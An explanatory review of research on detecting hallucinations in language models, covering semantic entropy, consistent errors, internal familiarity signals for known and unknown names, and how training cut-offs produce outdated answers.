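Comparing sampled answers word by word would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model decides. The researchers then calculate

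semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p),

where p is the probability of each meaning. If the model's probabilities are not available, the share of sampled answers with that meaning can take their place. For ten answers about an organist's year of birth, this gives:

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 1931 every time | 0 |
| 1931 seven times, 1930 twice, 1928 once | 0.80 |
| Ten different years | 2.30 |

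A high value means the answers vary widely. This exposes errors that Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change for no good reason. In one example, a model was asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, and it sometimes correctly named the variant KRAS G12C but other times named KRAS G12D.

The researchers tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, search-engine queries and arithmetic problems. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy measure that didn't account for meaning. But the method can group answers incorrectly. A model asked when a television service began sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method counted these as different answers and wrongly flagged them as guesses.

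In a smaller test, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 obscure people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online. They split the text into 150 claims and turned each claim into questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times without the rest of the biography. Measuring how much the answers varied identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. However, the P(True) method did slightly better once the researchers had discarded the most doubtful fifth of the claims.

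Those models are old, and P(True) improved with model size in the tests, so direct questioning might have caught up. Later results are mixed. Agreement across samples ranked GPT-4.1's SimpleQA answers more accurately than direct questioning did, but direct questioning did better for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA.

### When every answer is different and right

A model's answers can vary even when it isn't guessing. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming one person who received the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, which Martin Perl and Frederick Reines shared. A model that knows this may name Perl five times and Reines five times, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.69 even though every answer is right.

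Wang and colleagues wrote 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers, on subjects such as awards, rivers and political offices. Llama 3.1 70B was right on 48.0% of the questions with one correct answer and 61.7% of those with six. Its confidence, measured by agreement across samples, fell from 51.3% to 35.9%, so it was slightly too high for questions with one correct answer and far too low for those with six.

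Confidence fell more for this model than for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where it dropped by only 5.6 percentage points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model knows more of the correct answers and so switches between them more often, which makes it look less knowledgeable than it is.

Their remedy is to add up the probabilities that the model gives to its sampled answers, instead of using only the most common one. If it gives Perl 50% and Reines 40%, the sum is 90%, which suggests knowledge. If it gives ten unfamiliar names 3% each, the sum is only 30%, although the answers vary in both cases. On all the questions combined, this method had an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.753 for agreement.

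The gain is small, and careful wording can avoid part of the problem. For example, the question "When did Perl receive the Nobel Prize in Physics?" has only one right answer. DINCO's contradiction weight also helps in principle, because claims naming two people who could both have won the prize shouldn't count as rivals. This works only if the small model that compares the claims classifies them as compatible.

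### Guesses that stay the same

Repeated sampling doesn't catch a wrong guess that a model makes every time. A model that knows nothing about a Polish violinist except her surname may always say she was born in Warsaw. The answers agree because Warsaw is the obvious guess. In a press release from the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar acknowledged this limit of semantic entropy: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

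*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that a small Mistral model gave 1851 as the founding year of the University of San Diego with 97.6% confidence. The university was founded in 1949, and the right answer ranked 95th among the model's candidates for the next word fragment. The paper also reports confident errors on well-known facts, where a model came close to giving the right answer. One model placed the Battle of Waterloo in France with 98.9% confidence, although Belgium had ranked second at an earlier stage of its processing.

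Rewording the question doesn't always help either. In an example from *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), a model chose a passage that gave 1992 as the year a man named Tarracino retired, and it mostly kept to that passage when the prompt changed. He had retired in 1989, and the model corrected itself only after receiving a document with the right year.

How common such errors are depends on how strictly they are defined. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers on a set of general questions were identical in all ten runs. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) count an error as consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 randomly sampled ones all have the same wrong meaning. They tested nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions.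 Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this continues in today's much stronger models, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

The amount of randomness in the sampling also matters. Suppose a model gives Warsaw 90% and Kraków 10%. At a temperature of 1, it draws answers with these probabilities, so the chance that all 15 answers are Warsaw is 0.9^15, or 21%. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them. Warsaw then gets 98.8%, and the chance of 15 identical answers rises to 83%. Some of the consistent errors they found might therefore have varied at a temperature of 1, the setting used in the tests of SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy.

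Tan and colleagues then tested how well different checks separate right answers from each kind of error. The ranges cover four models and two sets of questions:

| AUROC | Scattered errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on internal activity, trained on other questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Among the checks that needed no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting scattered errors, but it was no better than guessing on consistent ones. An error that never varies has an entropy of zero, so no right answer can look more certain. If 90% of the right answers also have an entropy of zero, they tie with the errors, and the other 10% look less certain. The AUROC is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45.

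Asking the model about its answer still gave some information, so a model may be uncertain about an answer that it always gives. Asking about rival answers can reveal the same uncertainty. If the model always answers Warsaw but also gives Kraków and Łódź 60% each when asked about them, DINCO will lower the confidence score for Warsaw. It can't do this for a misprinted date that the model has learned as fact, because the model will rate the rival dates as unlikely, just as it would if the learned date were right.

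A consistent error doesn't prove that the model lacks the right answer. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, took questions that small models reliably answered correctly when asked directly, and found other wordings that led the models to answer incorrectly. Depending on the test, the models were highly certain of 9% to 43% of these wrong answers. These high-certainty errors also persisted across different prompts more than other errors did. Simhi and colleagues distinguish them from what they call uninformed guesses, in which the model is just as certain but never had the right answer, though the two can look the same to someone who sees only the answers.

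Agreement can also mislead when the subject is a publication. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that on questions about citations, entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty about its output, was lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The study recommends looking citations up. It also notes that a model that always replies "I don't know" has low entropy, just like one that always gives the right answer. A checker must therefore separate refusals from answers before measuring agreement.

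*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* proposes training a model to vary its answers when it is uncertain, so that repeated sampling can expose more of its guesses. Tan and colleagues instead use a second model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5 14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen's errors were consistent. Adding a classifier that reads a second model's internal activity improved the detection of consistent errors in every test. For Qwen2.5 7B on trivia questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.87.

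Part of that gain may come from using a larger second model, which has learned more facts. But in one test, even a Llama model with 3 billion parameters slightly improved the check on Qwen2.5 7B. A second model can help because it tends to guess differently. If one model always gives 1931 as the organist's birth year and another always gives 1926, at least one is wrong, even if neither has learned the year.

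## How a model recognises an unfamiliar name

Repeated sampling and second opinions both need answers to compare, but a model's ignorance can show up earlier, while it is still reading the question. A person asked when Wilson Brown was born can say they don't recognise the name without considering any dates. Researchers have found a comparable reaction in the internal activity of language models.

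A name usually enters a model as several word fragments. Early layers combine these into a representation of the person or place, and later layers draw facts from it. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single neurons that give access to such a representation. They ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" for 200 popular entities and picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to each one. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers.

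When the researchers reversed the activity of the neuron for Barack Obama, the model lost most of its ability to recall facts about Obama but could still recall facts about Trump. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly specific effect. The Obama neuron also responded to most misspellings of the name. The evidence was weaker in the six other models, so this may be only one of several ways models store identities.

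The model has no such representation for a name it never learned. It could detect the absence without any information about the person, and later layers could use that signal to determine whether the model answers.

### Features for known and unknown names

Later research on familiarity signals builds on Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?* They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into parts that people can interpret. A single number in a layer's activity seldom means anything by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rewrite the layer's whole list of numbers as a sum:

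activity ≈ constant + a₁ × d₁ + a₂ × d₂ + a₃ × d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of numbers, called a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature in the current text. There are far more features than numbers in the list, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once, so most strengths are zero. The autoencoder learns the features itself, and researchers then work out what each one represents by looking at the texts in which it is active.

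Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata and asked two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for facts about them. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge that lucky guesses and failures of recall can put an entity in the wrong group.

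They then gave each feature a separation score:

separation score = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active.

For example, a feature that is active on 85% of the known players and 5% of the unknown ones scores 0.80. To find features for unknown entities, the researchers instead subtracted the known share from the unknown share. They wanted features that worked for every kind of entity, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types. A feature that scored 0.95 on players but 0.10 on songs would rank below one that scored 0.60 on all four types.

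The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on Michael Jordan, San Francisco, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on "Michael Joordan", "Anthon", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". One extra letter in Jordan's name was enough to activate this second feature, whereas Qwen's Obama neuron still responded to most misspellings. A typing error can therefore trigger the signal for an unfamiliar name in some cases and not in others.

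### Turning the signal up and down

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect what the model does or only accompany its ignorance. They added the features to the activity of Gemma's chat version and asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. The unaltered model declined some of them. With the "unknown" feature added, Gemma 2 2B declined nearly all, whatever the type of entity. When the researchers altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce this feature, it declined far less often.

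Adding the features also changed how Gemma answered questions about individual players. Gemma normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but invented an answer when the researchers added the "known" feature. When they added the "unknown" feature, it declined a question about a famous player.

These interventions were drastic: the added pattern was about twice as large as the model's normal activity. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. But a comparison with randomly chosen features of the same strength shows that the refusals did not come merely from disturbing the model.

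The autoencoders were trained on the version of Gemma that had only learned to predict text. The same features still controlled refusals in the chat version, so the later training probably used a signal that already existed.

The signal also seems to affect recall. Some components in the later layers, called attention heads, copy facts from the representation of a name to where the model writes its answer. They give more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature made them give less weight to a name, even a known one.

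Asking the model what it knows gives a different result from reading this activity. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Adding the features moved these replies in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown entities.

Researchers have since become more cautious about sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that detectors built on sparse autoencoder features can fail on data that differ from the training examples, because the features don't carry over. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are still valuable for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, even if other methods are better at detecting concepts that researchers can specify in advance. Researchers can now specify familiarity in advance, and later studies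 have measured it without sparse autoencoders.

### Declining by default

Experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, show how a familiarity signal can lead to an answer or a refusal. When the model continues the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes "pickleball". When a user asks which sport Batkin plays, it replies that it has no definite record of such a person.

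Researchers traced the features that led to the second reply. Any conversation between a user and the assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model tends to decline at first. A name also activates "unknown name" features by default, which strengthen this tendency. If the model recognises the name, "known entity" features suppress both groups. The model answers "basketball" for Michael Jordan because his name activates the "known entity" features. It declines for Batkin, whose name does not activate them.

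This resembles the lack-of-knowledge inference in people, except that the conclusion is "I can't answer" rather than "it is false".

The researchers tested the account by changing the features. Strengthening the "known" features for Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport, such as chess. Weakening them for Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most effects required very large changes. The account therefore explains only part of what happens.

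The mechanism can also fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the information requested. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name had activated some of the "known" features, though less strongly than Jordan's did, and these held back the refusal, so the model guessed. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer.

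### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured both recognition and factual knowledge of the same people. It tested four versions of Bielik, a Polish model family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test included 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones, and the same numbers of cities, writers and musicians. Each question asked who or what the name referred to and asked for a one-sentence answer.

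Brzezinka read the models' activity at the end of the question, before they wrote anything. The idea was that a familiar name would excite a few neurons strongly, while an unfamiliar one would spread the activity more thinly. If pᵢ is a neuron's share of the total squared activity in a layer, then

effective number of active neurons = 1 / Σ pᵢ².

Four neurons with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9. Four equal shares give 4. Neither this measure nor a related one based on entropy needs a trained classifier. The AUROCs below use the better of the two for each model:

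| Bielik model | AUROC, famous against invented athletes | AUROC, famous against obscure athletes | Famous athletes always described correctly, strict grading | The same, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.984 | 0.994 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.957 | 1.000 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.972 | 0.971 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

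Even the smallest model's activity clearly distinguished famous athletes from the rest, but that model could not reliably describe any of them under strict grading, which required all five answers about an athlete to be correct. Small models mostly identified the person correctly but added invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The strict grader also penalised answers cut off by the length limit, which is one reason for the lenient column. Reliability rose steeply with model size under both standards, while the familiarity signal was already near its maximum in the smallest model.

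Brzezinka chose the best-performing layer after seeing the results, which inflates the AUROCs. With randomly shuffled labels, the same procedure gave an average of about 0.65. The AUROCs with the real labels were far higher, and they stayed between 0.93 and 0.97 when Brzezinka chose the layer using half of the names and tested it on the other half. Trained classifiers scored even higher, and a classifier trained on one type of entity generally worked on the others.

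The models almost never acted on the signal. They wrote 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about people who were obscure or didn't exist, but declined only twice and hedged once. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it didn't prevent them. With the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4-12B declined all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and seven of the famous ones. Whether a model declines therefore depends on its training as well as its ability to recognise names.

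The most important result for a self-check is that Brzezinka could not consistently predict, from the models' activity, which famous athletes a model would describe wrongly. A classifier reached an AUROC of 0.93 with the largest model, but that test included only nine errors among 42 athletes, and in some other tests classifiers did no better than chance. The signal could show that a model had never come across "Roman Lewandowicz", but not that it would give Lewandowski a false title.

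Sampling seemed to do better, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87 for separating correct answers from wrong ones. But that test mixed the famous athletes with the obscure and invented ones, so it doesn't show that sampling would find the errors about Lewandowski.

### Wrong answers that look like memories

An obscure fact about a famous person is difficult for a familiarity check because the model has relevant information but not the fact in question. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together, and the same association gives the right answer when the sentence is about where he studied or worked. For an obscure name such as Brenda Johnston, a model may write "Portland" without drawing on any association with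 her.

The researchers separated these two kinds of error by blocking the flow of information from the name to the answer. They classified an error as associated with the name if this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, and as unassociated otherwise. Of 12,293 answers from Llama 3 8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors.

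Existing methods distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but the range for associated errors was only 0.48 to 0.69. Associated errors resembled correct answers partly because Cheang and colleagues had put the errors that relied most on the name in that group. But they also resembled correct answers in parts of the model's processing that the sorting had not used, such as how strongly the early layers represented the name.

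The split depends on popularity:

| Llama 3 8B's answers | Least-viewed subjects | Most-viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |

About one error in 95 looked like a memory among the least-viewed subjects, compared with 14 in 48 (29%) among the most-viewed. A check based on internal activity should therefore miss a larger share of errors about famous people, though most errors about them were still detectable.

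Specific learned links, rather than fame in general, seem to mislead the model. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) examined questions in which a model could confuse one scientist with another. Models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would produce. In one GPT configuration, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. The paper attributes the errors to learned links between a person and an institution, award or field, which can override a detail in the question that rules the person out. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) similarly found that in about 20 to 40% of wrong answers, the model's answer appeared together with the subject more often than the correct answer did.

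Other signals concern the answer more than the name. In an older Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that distinguished correct from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.73, on questions the model didn't decline. In ordinary text, the same feature was active on statements that something was undisclosed or still under investigation. It could help check facts about well-known subjects, but at 0.73 it would miss many errors or raise many false alarms.

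### How familiar is familiar?

Most real names fall between the extremes of famous and invented. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested whether the signal also distinguishes degrees of familiarity. The study used 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, divided into ten groups by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented names. For each of twelve models, Brzezinka trained a classifier to tell the most popular names from invented ones, then compared its scores for all the real names with their page views.

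| Model family | Training | Correlation between familiarity score and page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik | Mainly Polish | 0.35–0.57 |
| PLLuM | Other models trained further on Polish text | 0.28–0.36 |
| Gemma-4 | Multilingual | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 | Multilingual | −0.01–0.11 |

The signal was graded in the models trained heavily on Polish text and almost flat in the others. Size mattered much less, since Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters reached a correlation of only 0.11. Two of the PLLuM models can be compared directly with the models they came from, and further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. This is good evidence that the signal depends on the text a model was trained on, and that a person who is famous in one country can be unfamiliar to a capable model trained mostly on text from elsewhere.

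Accuracy also rose with popularity. The largest Bielik model answered correctly 6% of the time for the least-viewed tenth of the names and 68% for the most-viewed tenth. On the real names in the test, its familiarity score separated mostly wrong from mostly correct answers with an AUROC of 0.76. This is consistent with the poor results on famous athletes, because familiarity varies much less among people who are all famous.

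Brzezinka also repeated the experiment of turning familiarity up and down, this time in Gemma-4-12B with the athletes from the earlier test. This meant computing the average difference in activity between famous names and the rest, then adding or subtracting it while the model wrote. Subtracting it raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Adding it lowered refusals about obscure and invented ones from 73% to zero, and the model made up fluent biographies instead. Random changes of the same size never produced a refusal and often reduced the text to nonsense. The main weakness is that Brzezinka used the same 42 athletes in each group to compute the difference and to test it.

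But familiarity alone did not determine whether Gemma declined. In the larger test, it declined 52 to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. Its training had apparently made it especially cautious about biographies. The largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models never declined in 1,600 answers each, although real and invented names produced distinguishable activity in all three.

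### Invented names that sound real

A model should be able to reject an invented name because it has never seen the name before, but the parts of the name may be familiar. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains more than 60,000 such names, made by recombining pieces of real names and technical terms, such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", "Dock Hill miners' strike" and "levamisole dermatitis". It excludes names of people and includes only names that never appear in a collection of web pages, books and papers totalling 2.3 trillion word fragments. A few of the names may still belong to real things, since no collection is complete.

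The researchers asked some questions that left open whether the thing existed and others that took it for granted. The results for invented events, works and places include these:

| Share of questions the model answered instead of declining | Does it exist? | Where did it take place? |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning setting | 5% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 15% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 36% |
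| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 4% |

When asked directly whether the thing existed, gpt-oss-20b nearly always declined to confirm it, but it usually supplied a location when the question assumed the thing existed. Llama avoided this, though partly by declining more in general. Models that declined most often on invented names also tended to decline more often on common ones.

This complicates the advice to check a claim with an open question. "When was the festival founded?" doesn't suggest a date, but it still implies that the festival exists. A checker can reduce this problem by first asking whether it does.

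A "no" to that question is weak evidence that something doesn't exist. In Jung and Gonen's tests, the rate at which models declined on invented names correlated at 0.76 with their rate on rare real names and at 0.32 with their rate on common ones. Similarly, in the Bielik results, activity separated obscure from invented athletes with AUROCs of only 0.70 to 0.82, and the smallest model's result was no better than shuffled labels can produce by chance. Trained classifiers do better, but they may be partly detecting spelling. In the graded study, a program given only the letters of the names separated real from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.79, while classifiers reading the largest models' activity scored 0.86 to 0.93.

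A name can be familiar to a model without belonging to anything real. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats characters from well-known fiction as familiar, because a model's training data probably included a great deal about them, and newly made-up entities as unfamiliar. Sherlock Holmes should be far more familiar to a model than a real detective whose name appeared once in a local newspaper.

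The model may also have invented the name, for instance by citing a court case that never happened. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained classifiers to catch such inventions while the model writes. A web search established which names in the models' answers were made up, and the classifiers then learned to recognise them from the models' activity on each word fragment. The classifiers worked on models with up to 70 billion parameters and did far better than checks based on the models' uncertainty. They also detected wrong answers to mathematical problems, so they probably pick up more than unfamiliar names.

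### One name, several people

Suppose the church organist whose birth year the model never learned is called Michael Jordan. The name would activate the "known" features as strongly as ever, because they respond to the basketball player. Unless the rest of the question distinguishes the organist from the player, a familiarity check would classify the subject as known.

Shared names are common enough to cause errors. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) collected 500 names that each belong to more than one Wikipedia entry (4.6 on average) and had models write biographies for them. The models could combine facts about several people into one life story. Splitting such a biography into atomic claims doesn't expose the error. If one namesake was born in Leeds and another won a chess title, a checker who looks up the two claims separately can find support for both. To catch the mistake,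 the checker has to establish which person each claim is about before judging whether it is true.

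## Facts newer than the training data

A model's training text stops at a date called its knowledge cut-off. A claim about something later can involve a new name or a new fact about an old name. If a singer releases a first song after the cut-off, the title is unfamiliar, and the model may detect that it has learned nothing about it. A state that gets a new governor after the cut-off is still familiar, and the model still has the previous governor's name as an answer.

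### New names

Ferrando and colleagues tested their familiarity features on the titles of 283 songs released after August 2024, which they took as the models' cut-off:

| Share of new song titles | "Unknown" feature active | "Known" feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |

The signal points the right way in all three models but is far from complete. Between a quarter and nearly half of the titles didn't activate the "unknown" feature, and in the smallest model at least 41% activated neither feature.

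Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some of the titles may have been in the training text. Songwriters often reuse titles, so a model may recognise an older song of the same name. This could account for part of the 22% for Gemma 2 9B. The same problem arises with people who share a name.

### Old answers that used to be right

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, asked Llama 2 7B, whose training text ends in September 2022, who governs Pennsylvania in 2024. The model named Tom Wolf, but Josh Shapiro had taken over in January 2023. Suppose the model had written "Tom Wolf is the governor of Pennsylvania" and then had to check this from memory. Each form of self-check would probably approve it:

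- **Asking whether the claim is true.** The training text contains many pages that support the claim.
- **Asking a separate question.** "Who is the governor of Pennsylvania?" produces "Wolf" again, which matches the claim.
- **Repeated sampling.** The model answers "Wolf" nearly every time, so the semantic entropy is close to zero.
- **Asking about rivals.** In September 2022 Shapiro was only a candidate, so the model should give "Josh Shapiro is the governor" a low rating.
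- **Familiarity.** Pennsylvania and Wolf are both well known.

These checks test whether the model has learned the claim, and it has. A second model makes the same mistake if its training ended around the same time. But a model trained a year later may answer "Shapiro", so a disagreement between an older and a newer model is a useful sign that a fact has changed.

A model can be misled in the same way by having no memory of an event. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) gives the example of asking a model when the boxer George Foreman died. He died on 21 March 2025, but a model trained earlier might reply that he is still alive. However famous Foreman was, the model can't infer that he is alive from having no memory of his death.

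A model may also give advice based on an outdated fact. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The model relied on older, less protective limits and didn't mention that the EU had adopted 15 as its limit in February 2024. Such a question doesn't show that its answer depends on a recent change.

### Telling outdated answers from current ones

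FreshQA, a set of questions from 2023, was an early test of whether models give outdated answers. For their 2026 study, Elbadry and colleagues used Wikidata's lists of past and present heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners, which let them tell an outdated name from an invented one. They tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 3,511 questions.

When a fact had changed since the cut-off and the model got it wrong, it named a real earlier holder in 14% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. Otherwise it gave a name that wasn't on the list. The two Gemma 2 models have the same cut-off, but the smaller one named an earlier holder in 27% of these errors and the larger one in 48%. A model that has learned more office-holders can give more outdated answers, so such answers may make up a larger share of the errors in today's leading models, which the study didn't test.

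The models were somewhat less certain of outdated answers than of correct ones. The average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for outdated ones and 2.93 for invented ones. But the models were more certain of 31% of the outdated answers than of the median correct answer, and they repeated these outdated answers across samples. These figures cover only people who had left their posts before the cut-off, such as Thomas Tuchel, a former coach of Paris Saint-Germain. The training text probably named some of their successors too, so the models could be even more certain of an answer like "Wolf", which was still right at the cut-off.

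Elbadry and colleagues tested whether established checks could separate questions about changed facts from questions about unchanged ones. The average AUROCs were between 0.49 and 0.57, hardly better than guessing (0.5). However, the models also got most of the unchanged facts wrong, so uncertainty was common in both groups. The result therefore doesn't show that the checks can never tell an outdated answer from a correct one.

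A classifier trained on the models' internal activity to recognise changed facts did much better, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.95. The weights can't record an event that happened after training, so the classifier may be detecting signs that a change was likely. For example, Wolf's second and final term was due to end in January 2023, and that date would have appeared in text from before the cut-off.

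The researchers also gave identical questions to pairs of models, choosing posts that had changed holders between the two models' cut-offs. In at least 97.5% of comparisons, the classifier for the older model gave the higher score. They conclude that the classifier detects what each model has learned. But each model had its own classifier, trained according to that model's cut-off, so differences between the classifiers may account for some of the gap in scores. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would show only that Wolf had probably left office. It would not identify Shapiro as his successor.

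### Why a cut-off is not one date

Google DeepMind's model description, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), gives March 2026 as the cut-off but states that the model's knowledge may be limited to January 2025 in some domains. It doesn't list those domains, so a user who relies on the March 2026 date could overestimate how recent the model's knowledge of a subject is by 14 months.

Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two dates for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on public information up to July 2025, but its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable" only up to January 2025. In an April 2026 version of the page, the two dates were the same for one model and five months apart for two others.

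One reason for the gap is that people keep writing about an event for years. Training text collected in July 2025 contains six years of articles about an event from July 2019, but only a few days of articles about an event from July 2025. Models learn a fact more reliably the more often it appears, so they learn the most recent facts least well.

Old text can also outweigh new text. *Dated Data* (2024) estimated an effective cut-off for each source of text, the date up to which a model has actually learned that source. These dates often differed greatly from the advertised cut-off. Newer collections of web pages still contained many old pages, and imperfect removal of duplicates made the problem worse. A model advertised with a 2023 cut-off might therefore have learned only the 2022 version of a tax code.

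van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, show what this does to answers. They asked two small OLMo 2 models about the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the Summer Olympics. They counted an answer as current if it was right in about 2023, when the training text ended. Before the models had any training as assistants, only 4% of their answers were current, while 81% were real but older and 15% were invented. These models gave outdated answers even to questions that their training text could have answered.

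Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about treatment guidelines that had changed. Models chose the correct recommendation less often for newer guidelines, and accuracy declined gradually rather than dropping sharply at the training cut-off. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because other texts have had more time to cite the older guidelines. Similarly, *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that models did worse on French trivia about recent decades than on historical or timeless questions, though the difference was smaller for several larger models.

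### Measuring the effective cut-off

For news, the drop is often sharp enough to date. Pęzik and colleagues wrote 1,713 questions about events between 2021 and 2025, roughly seven for each week, and told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. Another model graded the answers, and a statistical procedure looked for dates at which the scores fell:

| Model | Cut-off according to the company | Cut-off according to the model | Scores fell in | Declined after the last fall |
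|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | Mar 2024, Jun 2024 | 99% |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | Apr 2025 | Feb 2023, Jan 2025 | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 32% |

The last fall in score comes close to the company's stated cut-off for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but six to ten months before it for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b. A fall doesn't always show missing knowledge, because the grading gives no credit for "I don't know" and a company can train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date, even if the weights contain some of the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge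 can also extend a few months past its stated cut-off. The release date is the only firm limit on how recent that knowledge can be.

Performance falls twice for several models, which Pęzik and colleagues think may reflect separate phases of training. That may be true of some, but the earlier fall comes in the second half of February 2023 for at least 11 models from nine companies. It seems unlikely that so many companies ended a phase of training in the same fortnight. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the companies may have used a common source that contains less text from after that point.

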